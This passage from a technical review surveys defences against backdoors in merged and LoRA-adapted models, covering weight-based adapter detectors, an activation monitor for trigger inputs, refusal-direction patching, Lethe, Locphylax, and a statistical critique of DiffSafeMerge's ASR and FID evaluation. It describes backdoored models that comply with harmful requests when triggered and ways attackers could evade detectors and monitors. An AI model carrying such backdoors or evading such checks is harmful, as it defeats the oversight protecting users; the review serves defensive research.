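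The disadvantage is that both methods can also weaken skills that come from clean sources. If a score correctly singles out one compromised source, the defender can leave the traffic-sign source at full strength. LFPM halves the traffic-sign source along with everything else, and IBVS subtracts a vector that may overlap with what that source learned. A user who needs the traffic-sign skill could try training the new vector on traffic signs as well as ImageNet photographs, but nobody has published a test of this.

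They also require more from the defender. DiffSafeMerge needs eight clean images and no labels, while LFPM needs thousands of labelled images. In the LFPM comparison, IBVS took 3.7 hours because it had to train two models, while LFPM took 19 minutes. A service that often merges models from the same reference could probably train the IBVS vector once and reuse it. LFPM would have to start again for each merge, because it trains its prompt and its new model against one particular merge.

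## Language-model adapters and a trusted base model

DiffSafeMerge, DAM and LFPM all need a clean reference, and someone merging downloaded models can't always be sure of having one. Many users of language models are more likely to have one, because developers often share a fine-tuned language model as an adapter, a small file of weight changes that works only with the original model. The user can download the original directly from the company that made it, so the adapter's uploader never handles that copy.

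### How an adapter stores its changes

LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the technique behind the adapters in this section, leaves the base model's weights frozen. For each weight matrix W0 that the developer wants to adapt, training produces two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product is the change:

W = W0 + BA

A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. Here 16 is the adapter's rank, which limits how many independent directions the change can have.

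In a merge, W0 is the reference and BA is the task vector, so merging several adapters with coefficients ci gives

W = W0 + Σ ci Bi Ai

The defender can read each task vector directly from its adapter file, without working out which ancestor to subtract. Lowering a task vector's coefficient leaves W0 unchanged, so it shrinks the merged model toward the reference without a special step. The user still has to trust the base model.

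### Scoring an adapter from its weights

R3S runs a merge hundreds of times to score its blocks, whereas Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, don't run the model. They expect a backdoor to put much of the adapter's weight change, BA, into a single direction because it is a simple rule linking one trigger to one response.

The singular values of BA, σ1 ≥ σ2 ≥ …, give the strength of the change in each direction. The detector computes five features for each of the four attention matrices in one layer, giving 20 numbers per adapter. The table shows how well each feature alone separated clean from poisoned adapters, averaged over the four matrices. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

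| Feature | What it measures | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ1 | Strength of the main direction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | Overall size of the change | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| σ1 / Σσ | Share of the main direction | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | How evenly the directions share the change | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | How far a few extreme weights stand out | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

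Suppose one adapter has singular values of 8, 1 and 1, and another has 4, 3 and 3. The largest singular value's share of the total is 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second, and the entropies are 0.64 and 1.09. The first adapter looks more likely to be backdoored because it is more concentrated in one direction. Size was the weakest clue, so rejecting unusually large adapters would work badly.

A logistic regression combines the 20 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. For each model family, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated it on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, keeping a fifth of them aside to set the threshold. If the clean and poisoned scores in that fifth don't overlap, the threshold is a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest poisoned score. For example, if those scores were 0.2 and 0.8, the threshold would be 0.35. If the scores do overlap, the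 threshold is the value that maximizes the detection rate minus the false-positive rate.

They then tested 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for each of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B. The detector classified all 300 correctly.

The result is strong, but the test was fairly easy. The new poisoned adapters had the same two kinds of trigger and the same poisoning rates as the calibration set, and the clean ones came from four of the same eight datasets. None of the fifty clean adapters raised a false alarm, but the true false-positive rate could still be almost 6%, which would mean wrongly flagging hundreds of adapters on a site with 10,000 clean ones.

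The layer matters too. The main tests applied LoRA to layer 21, which scored 0.79 on a combined measure of how separable the two groups were, compared with 0.07 for layer 9.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker isn't trying to evade the detector. They say an attacker who knew about the detector could try to spread the malicious change over more directions or matrices, and that robustness to such attackers remains an open problem.

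Calibration gives the detector an absolute scale, which R3S lacks, so every adapter in a clean merge can pass. It requires 500 labelled adapters for each new model family. The tests covered only single adapters. A defender would have to score each adapter before merging, because the sum of two rank-16 changes can have a rank of 32, and the calibrated features would no longer mean the same thing.

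### Watching the directions that fine-tuning changed

The best evidence of a backdoor is the trigger itself, which eventually arrives if an attacker uses it. The monitor that Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, built is meant to catch it at that moment. It starts from the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base = Σ σi ui viᵀ

Each ui is a direction in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output, and σi is the strength of that change. The monitor keeps the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer, or 1,280 directions for a 32-layer model. While the model handles ordinary conversations, the monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations (the numbers passing through the network) and each direction. It flags any later input whose similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's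 range, then widens the range to include the new value.

False alarms become rarer with use. After n ordinary inputs, the next one has about a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls below 1% after 256,000 inputs, although the real rate can fall below that level much sooner because one unusual input may set several records at once.

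Zhong and Raghunathan tested models whose backdoors make them comply with harmful requests. The table gives the share of triggered conversations that had been flagged by the time the model finished its answer.

| How the attacker trained the model | Triggered, flagged | False positives, ordinary chats | False positives, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% | 0.20–0.39% |
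| LoRA, several alternative triggers | 66.7% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| All weights, three kinds of trigger | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% | 0.07–0.12% |
| Poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% | 0.26% |

The detection rate in the second row is below the range of 93% to 100% given in the paper's text. Zhong and Raghunathan think this is because the trigger words, a recent year and the name of an AI company, were common in the ordinary conversations. The normal ranges would then already have included them. A repeat with different trigger words gave a much better result. This monitor may therefore miss a backdoor whose trigger words are common.

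The operator also has to act on the first alarm. Because the monitor widens its range each time, a second use of the same trigger could pass as normal. One possible response is to remove the suspicious component from the activation a before the next layer receives it:

a_new = a − (a · u)u

All these tests used single fine-tuned models. In a merge, a backdoor's direction could drop out of the top 20, because a lower coefficient on its source weakens it and directions from the other sources may rank above it. A defender who had the separate adapters could extract the directions from each one before merging, but Zhong and Raghunathan did not test this.

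### LoRA-Patch

Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, use probes chosen for one type of backdoor, the type that makes a chat model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. They give the base model and the adapted model the same harmful and harmless prompts, none of which contains the trigger. In each layer, they compute a refusal direction from the activations h:

r = (mean of h on harmful prompts) − (mean of h on harmless prompts)

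A clean adapter should leave this direction roughly where it was in the base model. On Llama 3.1 8B, a clean adapter for maths problems moved it moderately, and five backdoored adapters moved it further. One clean adapter is limited evidence, but LoRA-Patch applies the same correction to every adapter, so it doesn't require identifying the backdoored ones.

The correction uses two directions of length 1. The first, b, is the base model's refusal direction. The second, o, is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction that is at right angles to b. While the model writes its answer, the patch changes the activations in each of the last eight layers:

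h_new = h + 1.1b + 0.6o

The combined push is about 29 degrees from the base model's refusal direction. Huo and colleagues include o so that the push suits the adapted model's activations. The weights of the base model and the adapter do not change.

The size of LoRA-Patch's push doesn't depend on how far the adapter moved the refusal direction, whereas DiffSafeMerge cuts more deeply when the risk is higher. LoRA-Patch could therefore work partly by making the model more likely to refuse in general. The table shows percentages averaged over five attacks.

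| Base model | Adapter's task | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Maths | 76.8 | 39.0 | 72.3 | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | 73.7 | 40.2 | 70.6 | 69.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Maths | 78.2 | 50.1 | 59.7 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Common sense | 73.5 | 42.0 | 82.4 | 82.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Common sense | 75.4 | 60.4 | 79.7 | 80.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Common sense | 78.6 | 71.1 | 80.2 | 79.9 |

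The patch helps, but the adapters still can't be considered safe. Further fine-tuning, pruning and a training method that smooths the changes between layers all did worse on the maths adapters, with average ASRs between 72% and 80%. The patch lowered accuracy on clean maths adapters by at most 1.7 points, but maths scores wouldn't show whether the model had started refusing legitimate questions on sensitive subjects.

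The method is sensitive to which layers are patched. On Llama 3, patching the first eight layers or all 32 reduced accuracy to zero and left the ASR at 100%. Patching the middle layers reduced both to zero, so the model was no longer useful. The choice of harmless probes matters less, although general instructions worked better than maths problems, lowering the ASR of one attack from 56% to 34%.

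An attacker who knows about the patch can make it much less effective. Huo and colleagues trained backdoored adapters to keep their refusal directions close to the base model's. The patch reduced the attack success rate of these adapters by only 22% of its starting value, compared with an average of 56% for ordinary backdoored adapters.

LoRA-Patch corrects a model toward its base model, so it can't remove a backdoor that the base model also has. It also needs access to the model's activations, which many hosted services don't provide. I don't expect it to work on backdoors unrelated to refusal, such as one that inserts an advertisement or mislabels a film review. The tests included no backdoors of this kind and used one adapter at a time. In principle, the patch could run on a merge, since it only compares a finished model with its base.

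### Lethe

Arora and colleagues diluted backdoors by averaging models. A user who suspects that a fine-tuned model has a backdoor can also dilute it without already having another suitable model to merge in. *Lethe*, by Chen, Sun and colleagues, covers the case of a user who paid an outside company to fine-tune a language model and still has the training data. The user trains a small clean LoRA version of the original model on about a tenth of that data, then merges it with the model the company returned.

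The merge follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line:

θ = [sin((1 − t)φ) / sin φ] · θ_suspect + [sin(tφ) / sin φ] · θ_clean

Here φ is the angle between the two sets of weights, and t sets the clean model's share. The angle between two models fine-tuned from the same base is normally very small, so the result should be close to a weighted average. Ordinary linear merging did about as well in the tests on Llama 2.

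Lethe also dilutes the prompt by picking out keywords, looking up their definitions in the dictionary database WordNet and adding these to the user's text. The definitions are meant to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. Most of the reduction in ASR comes from merging, however. In one attack on Llama 2, merging alone cut the ASR from 100% to 12.9%, and adding definitions brought it down to 3.1%.

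The table shows selected results for the complete method, in per cent. The clean score is accuracy or answer quality, depending on the task.

| Model and task | ASR before | ASR after | Clean score before | Clean score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, emotions in tweets | 100 | 3.1 | 91.3 | 93.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 38.0 | 8.0 | 95.0 | 94.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, chat, first attack | 75.0 | 16.0 | 74.0 | 85.0 |
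| DeepSeek-R1 7B, chat, second attack | 5.0 | 0 | 93.0 | 79.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, writing code | 29.0 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 11.6 |

With Lethe, the ASR stayed below 7% in every classification test that Chen and colleagues report for GPT2-XL, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1. The chat tests were harder. The trade-off in the fourth row is poor, because Lethe lowered quality by 14 points to remove a backdoor that hardly worked. On clean models, Lethe changed accuracy by less than one point.

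A user without clean data can generate some with another language model. With 1,600 synthetic examples, the ASR on the emotion task was 6.7%, and accuracy fell to 86.2%. Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who prepared for the merge by subtracting a clean model from the backdoored one. They report an ASR after the defence of 15.3% in their table but 8.6% in their text. Both figures are higher than the 3.1% for the ordinary attack.

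Lethe uses merging to remove a backdoor from a single suspect model. Chen and colleagues did not test it on a merge of several people's models, where the user would probably need clean training data for each source model's task.

### Locphylax

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Locphylax, a method that starts by training more backdoors into the suspect model. Like IBVS, it relies on the idea that a backdoor the defender creates can help against an unknown one, but IBVS subtracts the defender's backdoor instead of adding it.

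In the first stage, the defender teaches the model to give a fixed, harmless reply to two triggers that the defender has chosen. The training loss has two parts:

L = L_answers + α · L_cluster

The first part rewards the right answers on clean inputs and the fixed reply on triggered ones. The second pulls the model's final-layer representations of the two triggers together. The weight α scales the second part to a similar size to the first. For example, if the parts start at 2 and 300, an α of 0.01 brings the second down to 3.

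Lin and colleagues found that the attacker's trigger, which the defender has never seen, then tends to join the same cluster and also produce the harmless reply. In the second stage, the defender fine-tunes the model to answer correctly when the known triggers are present. If the unknown backdoor now depends on the same parts of the network, this fine-tuning should remove it too.

Some evidence supports that explanation. In a backdoored Qwen model, Lin and colleagues disabled individual attention heads, which move information between words, in the layers most important to the backdoor. Disabling one head reduced the success of the attacker's trigger by about 40% on average before the first stage and by about 94% after it. The important layers had also moved to those used by the new backdoors.

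The main tests used three kinds of trigger (a word, a phrase and a paragraph), each of which made the model add a harmless word to its answer. The figures are percentages, averaged over the three kinds of trigger.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95.6 | 5.9 | 93.5 | 94.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 2.9 | 95.1 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.3 | 4.4 | 94.3 | 94.4 |

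The average MMLU score barely changed, from 63.4% to 63.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left ASRs of about 90% on Llama and Qwen, so the added backdoors seem to contribute to the defense. Locphylax also reduced the ASR to 8.3% or less for backdoors that attackers had planted through human feedback or by editing weights directly.

The defence worked less well when the trigger was a sentence structure instead of particular words. The attack success rate was still 23.1% afterwards, perhaps because a grammatical pattern has less in common with the defender's two phrases. All the tests used single models. The method retrains the whole suspect model on clean examples, which a merging service may not have for every skill in the merge.

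### Probing, scoring and shrinking in a merge

Merged language models have therefore been tested much less than single models in this literature. Averaging and module switching weakened backdoors in merged text classifiers, but neither method probes the sources or shrinks them according to a score. *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks designed for merged language models and reports that standard defences either failed to stop them or reduced usefulness too much.

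The first two steps of DiffSafeMerge, probing and scoring, each have a partial counterpart here, but shrinking by the score has none:

| Step | Closest test on language models | Tested on a merge of several sources? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without the trigger | LoRA-Patch's harmful and harmless prompts | No, single adapters |
| Score the sources | The weight detector's 20 features | No, single adapters |
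| Shrink by the score | None of the methods in this section | No |
| Dilute without a score | Averaging | Yes, mostly on classifiers |

The probes would need the most redesign. R3S adds a disturbance of fixed size to a diffusion model's noise, but text is made of separate words, and changing one word can change the meaning of the whole prompt. A designer could instead disturb the numbers that represent the words. The check on clean quality would be easier to adapt, because a language model's error in predicting the next word could replace denoising loss.

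Scoring adapters from their weights avoids the problem of choosing probes, and adapters are easy to shrink, but the score can't be used to decide how far to shrink them. Multiplying an adapter by 0.5 halves its size and its largest singular value, which are the detector's two weakest features. The other three features don't change, so an adapter whose backdoor no longer works after shrinking could look almost as suspicious as before.

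## Measuring backdoor removal against clean quality

Comparisons of defences have to weigh backdoor removal against clean quality, because a defence can remove any backdoor by ruining the model or preserve clean quality perfectly by doing nothing. The way the two are weighed can change which defence ranks first. *DiffSafeMerge* includes results for every merge, so its results show how much the choice matters. Figures labelled "author's calculation" come from arithmetic on published results and don't appear in the papers.

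### Six methods on the same 14 merges

Zhang and colleagues compared DiffSafeMerge with the undefended merge and four other methods. DMM trains a new model to imitate the source models' combined predictions. MaxFusion runs all the sources and combines their predictions at each step, so it doesn't produce a single merged model. Clean fine-tuning trains the averaged model a little further on clean images. ANP, first designed for classifiers, disables neurons that it links to a backdoor.

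Each cell shows the ASR in per cent, then the FID, both from the first seed. "One" and "two" refer to the number of backdoored sources. When there are two targets, the ASR shown is the higher of the two.

| Merge | No defence | DMM | MaxFusion | Clean fine-tuning | ANP | DiffSafeMerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | |
| BadMerging, one | 100 / 429.4 | 99.5 / 62.0 | 0 / 56.0 | 0.2 / 53.7 | 0 / 247.5 | 0 / 50.1 |
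| BadMerging, two | 100 / 434.3 | 99.0 / 61.9 | 99.6 / 62.7 | 92.2 / 54.3 | 0 / 243.9 | 0 / 59.8 |
| BadDiffusion, one | 0 / 48.7 | 0 / 51.4 | 0 / 51.9 | 0 / 56.1 | 0 / 213.8 | 0 / 51.5 |
| BadDiffusion, two | 0 / 48.6 | 0 / 51.9 | 98.0 / 53.0 | 0 / 54.1 | 0 / 266.8 | 0 / 50.0 |
| UIBDiffusion, one | 0 / 46.3 | 0 / 47.4 | 0 / 51.5 | 0 / 54.7 | 0 / 268.7 | 0 / 49.7 |
| UIBDiffusion, two | 0 / 45.8 | 0 / 47.0 | 93.1 / 49.6 | 0 / 56.8 | 0 / 218.6 | 0 / 46.6 |
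| VillanDiffusion, one | 0 / 47.0 | 0 / 45.7 | 0 / 51.6 | 0 / 57.3 | 0 / 231.7 | 0 / 47.1 |
| VillanDiffusion, two | 0.2 / 48.9 | 0 / 46.7 | 100 / 49.2 | 0 / 62.0 | 0 / 256.3 | 0 / 46.9 |
| **CelebA-HQ** | | | | | | |
| BadMerging, one | 0 / 165.7 | 0 / 374.1 | 0 / 73.4 | 0 / 76.0 | 0 / 512.5 | 0 / 187.9 |
| BadMerging, two | 48.0 / 141.4 | 0 / 235.1 | 100 / 154.6 | 14.1 / 81.0 | 0 / 453.0 | 0 / 141.7 |
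| BadDiffusion, one | 0 / 93.2 | 0 / 176.7 | 0 / 60.6 | 0 / 83.1 | 0 / 418.6 | 0 / 63.8 |
| BadDiffusion, two | 0 / 82.2 | 0 / 205.0 | 100 / 60.9 | 0 / 140.8 | 0 / 452.7 | 0 / 77.6 |
| VillanDiffusion, one | 0 / 248.4 | 0 / 117.7 | 0 / 66.9 | 0 / 81.8 | 0 / 284.9 | 0 / 339.8 |
| VillanDiffusion, two | 0 / 186.0 | 0 / 138.1 | 53.5 / 139.6 | 0 / 102.4 | 0 / 386.4 | 0 / 186.6 |

Zhang and colleagues' main claim is that DiffSafeMerge has the lowest average FID among methods with zero ASR for every target on both datasets. This is correct, but the only other method that meets the condition is ANP, which severely degrades image quality. ANP averages an FID of 243 on CIFAR-10 and 418 on faces, against 50 and 166 for DiffSafeMerge.

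The table omits a stronger baseline, the reference alone, which did about as well as DiffSafeMerge in the control tests. Its FID doesn't depend on the attack, so one more value for faces would have shown whether DiffSafeMerge does better than discarding every source.

### Which method comes first under which rule

The table below applies four selection rules to the same results (author's calculations, except for the first row).

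| Rule | First on CIFAR-10 | First on CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ASR in all 14 merges, then lowest average FID | DiffSafeMerge, 50.2 | DiffSafeMerge, 166.2 |
| The same, without the two merges used for tuning | DMM, 48.4 (DiffSafeMerge 48.6) | DiffSafeMerge, 166.2 (DMM 207.8) |
| ASR of at most 15% in every merge on that dataset, then lowest average FID | DiffSafeMerge, 50.2 | Clean fine-tuning, 94.2 |
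| Lowest average FID, whatever the ASR | DiffSafeMerge, 50.2 | MaxFusion, 92.7 |

The second row needs some care because Zhang and colleagues chose DiffSafeMerge's settings to work on the two BadMerging merges on CIFAR-10, the only two in which DMM failed. A user still should not trust DMM against BadMerging, but DiffSafeMerge's success on those two merges is weaker evidence that it works. Neither method failed on the other 12. Their FIDs were almost equal on CIFAR-10, and DiffSafeMerge's were clearly better on faces.

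The result in the third row depends on a single merge. Clean fine-tuning had a lower FID than DiffSafeMerge in four of the six face merges, and in three of those four, the merged model produced no target pictures after either defense. In the fourth, the merge of two BadMerging sources, 36 of 256 triggered images still matched the hat after clean fine-tuning. Clean fine-tuning failed badly on the same kind of merge on CIFAR-10, with an ASR of 92.2%.

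A tolerance of 15% can be too lenient because an attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt starts from fresh noise and succeeds 14.1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.859¹⁰, or about 78% (author's calculation). A strict limit therefore makes sense when anyone can query the model as often as they like, but less so when the trigger can only arrive occasionally and a person checks each image.

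Average FIDs also don't show how often one method beats another. DiffSafeMerge was at least as good as clean fine-tuning on both ASR and FID in nine of the 14 merges, and worse on FID with no advantage in ASR in three. In the other two, one method had the lower ASR and the other had the lower FID (author's count). However, seven of the nine wins were on CIFAR-10, by 4 to 15 FID points, while the three losses were all on faces, by 84 to 258 points. A user merging models for small object photographs could therefore reasonably choose a different method from a user merging models for faces.

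DiffSafeMerge does less well in the same count against no defence. Leaving the merge alone gave a lower FID and the same ASR in eight merges, while DiffSafeMerge was better or equal on both measures in five (author's count). Most of the eight differences in FID are small, and a defender can't know in advance which merges are safe. Using the defence therefore means accepting a small loss of quality in most merges, and a large loss in one or two, to prevent a serious failure in a few.

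### What the counts can support

The defended models produced no target picture in 3,072 triggered images for each CIFAR-10 target. A true rate slightly above zero could also give that result, so Zhang and colleagues report a 95% Wilson interval, a range of rates compatible with the count. When there are no hits in n trials, or when all n trials succeed, the formula is simple:

upper limit with no hits = z² / (n + z²)

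lower limit with all successes = n / (n + z²)

Here z is 1.96, the usual value for 95% confidence, so z² is about 3.84. For 3,072 images, the upper limit is 3.84 / 3,075.84, or 0.125%.

This limit applies to one trigger in one merged model. The three seeds change the random noise, but nobody retrained the backdoor between them, so the images aren't direct evidence about the next attacker's model. Evidence about other attackers' models has to be counted in merges, and there are very few in which a backdoor worked to begin with. The first two rows below are published limits, and the others are the author's calculations.

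| What is counted | Result | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Target pictures, one CIFAR-10 target | 0 of 3,072 | ASR at most 0.125% |
| Target pictures, one face target | 0 of 768 | ASR at most 0.498% |
| Merges with a working backdoor that the defence stopped | 4 of 4 | Success rate at least 51% |
| The same, without the merges used for tuning | 2 of 2 | At least 34% |
| The same, without the merge that began at 0.2% | 1 of 1 | At least 21% |

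The limits across merges are only a rough guide, because they treat the merges as a random sample of the attacks a defender might meet. Still, they show that although the ASR within a tested merge is known very precisely, the share of attacks that DiffSafeMerge can stop could be anywhere from about half upwards, even if every merge counts.

The merge that began at 0.2% adds almost no evidence that the defence works. If the defence had no effect and the two hits fell at random among the 1,024 undefended and 3,072 defended images, both would land in the undefended group about 6% of the time (author's calculation).

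That leaves only one held-out merge with a substantial backdoor, the merge of the two BadMerging face sources, and it uses the same attack that was used for tuning. Reaching a lower limit of 90% on the success rate would take 35 successes out of 35 (author's calculation), preferably with separately trained backdoors from several kinds of attack.

Small counts also make "zero ASR" an unreliable condition for including a method in a comparison. The other methods had one seed each, which for faces means 256 triggered images per target. A method with a true ASR of 0.5% would record no hits in 256 images about 28% of the time (author's calculation), so it could qualify by luck. Two matching images in 1,024 would disqualify clean fine-tuning in the merge with one BadMerging source on CIFAR-10. Requiring an upper limit on ASR below a stated rate would be fairer, provided that every method is tested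 on the same number of images.

### What counts as a hit

With a hit threshold of 0.05, an image that clearly resembles the target but has an error of 0.06 scores zero, the same as a blank image.

The undefended merge of two BadMerging face sources had an ASR of 48%, but most or all of its triggered images probably looked something like the hat. The average error over all of them was 0.042, compared with 0.252 after the defence, when no resemblance to the hat remained. For the undefended average to be as low as 0.042, the images that missed the threshold must have averaged only 0.05 to 0.08 (author's calculation). The published ASR therefore understates both the attack and what DiffSafeMerge achieved by stopping it.

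In another merge, the threshold makes a failure look like a success. When MaxFusion merged two BadDiffusion face sources, its ASR for the hat was zero, although its triggered images had an average error of 0.069 and a structural similarity to the hat of 0.57 out of 1. None of the errors was below the 0.05 threshold, so with that average, at most 38% of them could have been 0.10 or more. With a threshold of 0.10, the ASR would be at least 62% (author's calculation).

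DiffSafeMerge has a milder version of this problem in the merge of two VillanDiffusion face sources. Both DiffSafeMerge and clean fine-tuning have an ASR of zero there, but clean fine-tuning did better on the two finer measures. Its similarity was 0.08 and its FID was 102, compared with about 0.13 and 187 for DiffSafeMerge.

An attack can also produce the wrong target. In the CIFAR-10 merge of two BadMerging sources, the cat target never appeared, so every method scored zero for attack success. The undefended merge, DMM and MaxFusion had nearly the same error relative to the cat image, between 0.086 and 0.090, compared with 0.361 for DiffSafeMerge. All three may have generated the same wrong image, perhaps the hat, which they produced almost every time in the hat test. If so, the cat test recorded a safe result even though the models output an attacker's image. Comparing every triggered image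 with both targets would show whether this happened.

*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoors in diffusion models, reports the mean squared error without applying a cut-off when the target is one fixed picture. For other targets, such as swapping a dog for a cat or changing a picture's style, comparing pixels would be useless. The benchmark instead reports a success rate, using GPT-4o, a commercial model that can interpret images, to judge whether the target appeared. It also checks whether the rest of the prompt still shows up in the picture, because a backdoor that changes only one object is harder to notice than one that replaces everything.

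One perfect copy of the target among a hundred unrelated pictures barely changes the average error. Reporting the ASR at several thresholds, such as 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, would show both exact copies and near misses.

### FID from 256 images

The face results use FIDs computed from only 256 generated images per seed. Inception represents each image as 2,048 numbers, and computing FID requires their covariance, which measures how each pair of numbers varies together. A covariance estimated from 256 images can show variation in at most 255 independent directions, so it shows none in the other 1,793 (author's calculation).

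Too few images generally make FID too high. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) compared the training and test photographs of CIFAR-10. Both sets come from the same collection, so the true distance should be close to zero, but the FID was still about 8.1 with 10,000 images and was falling as more were added. The excess is roughly inversely proportional to the number of images. This suggests that a large part of the CIFAR-10 merges' typical score of 50, measured with 1,024 images, comes from the small sample and not from bad pictures.

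The excess also differs between models, as Chong and Forsyth found, and an invented example shows the consequence. Suppose that the measured FIDs of two models depend on the number of images N as follows:

model A: 50 + 10,000 / N

model B: 48 + 14,000 / N

With 1,000 images, A scores 60 and B scores 62, so A looks better because lower scores are better. With 2,000, both score 55. With 10,000, A scores 51 and B scores 49.4, and B is the better model.

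Repeating the test with new seeds doesn't reveal the error. Bińkowski and colleagues built an example in which 50,000 samples reliably gave the wrong order, and they warn that the small spread between repeated estimates can mislead people into trusting them. The three seeds in the DiffSafeMerge tests therefore show that its FIDs are repeatable, but not that they are accurate.

In one of several proposed corrections, Chong and Forsyth compute FID for different values of N, fit a straight line against 1/N, and read off the value where 1/N reaches zero. In the example, model A's scores of 60 at 1,000 images and 55 at 2,000 give 2 × 55 − 60 = 50, the correct value.

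But the straight-line correction is only an approximation. Chen and colleagues tested it in October 2026 on artificial data with 5,000 dimensions and a known true distance of 5. With 100,000 samples, the ordinary estimate was 37.9 and the straight-line correction gave −9.1, which is impossible for a distance. Their own methods, VALE and RTD, did much better. VALE fits a curve instead of a line, and a similar second-order curve gave 6.9. RTD estimates the correction terms directly and gave 4.9.

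On real image generators, VALE with 10,000 images was about as accurate as the straight line with 50,000, but 10,000 is still about 40 times the number of face images per seed in the DiffSafeMerge tests. Chen and colleagues also prove that, for normally distributed data, the number of samples needed grows with the square of the dimension for the ordinary estimate, but only in proportion to the dimension for RTD. No correction can be expected to make a score based on 256 images and 2,048 dimensions reliable.

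A different measure might. Bińkowski and colleagues proposed the Kernel Inception Distance, or KID, which uses the same Inception features but compares images in pairs:

KID = average k(g, g′) + average k(r, r′) − 2 × average k(g, r)

Here g and g′ are two different generated images, r and r′ are two different real ones, and k measures how similar two sets of features are:

k(x, y) = (x · y / 2,048 + 1)³

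If the generated images resemble the real ones, pairs drawn from different sets are as similar as pairs from the same set, and the KID is close to zero. A small sample makes the estimate noisy, but it is unbiased, so averaging over seeds brings it closer to the true value. FID is biased, and averaging doesn't remove the bias. Zhang and colleagues could calculate KID from the images they already have.

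It is hard to say how much of the comparison would change. Differences of two or three points on CIFAR-10, including DMM's lead in the merges not used for tuning, are too small to rely on. The gap between 94 and 166 on faces is much larger, but its size is uncertain because there are so few images.

Bias is also unlikely to explain all of the rise from 248 to 340 in the face merge with one VillanDiffusion source. Quality was still recoverable from the sources, since clean fine-tuning of the same merge scored 82 and MaxFusion scored 67.

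Some papers report the change in FID instead of its value, including *Diff-Cleanse* (2024), another defence for single diffusion models. This is useful when the starting model works well, but it overstates the benefit of repairing a broken one. On CIFAR-10, DiffSafeMerge lowers the average FID by 93 points, almost entirely because the undefended BadMerging models score about 430. Without the two tuning merges, DiffSafeMerge raises the average by 1 point (author's calculations). On faces, it raises the average by 13 points, while clean fine-tuning lowers the average by 59 (author's calculations).

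### Testing whether the sources' skills survive

A perfect FID couldn't show whether a defended merge still contains what its sources learned. FID does not measure where a model's ability came from, so in the DiffSafeMerge tests a defence that returned the reference would score about as well.

FID is also insensitive to the loss of rare skills. Suppose a source adds a kind of picture that makes up 2% of the merged model's output, or about 20 images in 1,024. Losing those pictures moves the average features by only 2% of the distance between them and the rest. FID squares that movement, so the first term of the formula changes by 0.04% of the squared distance (author's calculation). The covariance term would change too, but the total change could easily be smaller than the five-point spread between seeds.

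A retention test needs sources that can do something the reference can't. One could train a reference on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, fine-tune a clean source to add ships, and fine-tune a backdoored one to add horses. A separate classifier would then count the ships and horses among the untriggered images from each model. The share of a skill that survives is

retention = (defended merge − reference) / (intended merge − reference)

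Suppose the classifier labels 1% of the reference's images as ships (by mistake), 9% of the intended merge's, 7% of a DiffSafeMerge model's and 3% of those from a merge that shrinks everything equally. After subtracting the reference's 1% from each figure, retention is 6/8, or 75%, for DiffSafeMerge and 2/8, or 25%, for equal shrinkage. If both methods had stopped the backdoor, this invented result would be good evidence that the risk scores are worth computing. If both retained the same share of the ships, the scores would have added nothing.

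The published results can't be used to answer the question. Applying the same formula to the FIDs from the merge of two clean CIFAR-10 sources gives a retention of (51.21 − 50.92) / (50.36 − 50.92), or −52% (author's calculation). This figure is meaningless because the intended merge was only half a point better than the reference, so there was practically nothing to retain.

The evaluator should report retention separately for each source, because an average would hide a defence that keeps the compromised source's ability to draw horses but loses the clean source's ability to draw ships. The intended merge must also be able to draw both, or a loss caused by merging would be wrongly attributed to the defence.

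For classifiers, Yang and colleagues come close to such a test. They compare the merged model on each task with the source trained for it, using the source's accuracy as a target and its ASR as a limit. This works because each of their six sources was trained for a different task. The comparison doesn't separate losses caused by merging from losses caused by the defence, so the formula above includes the intended merge.

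### Backdoors that come back

An ASR of zero applies only to the version of the model that was tested. People often fine-tune a merged model further or merge it again, and either could restore a backdoor that is weakened but still present.

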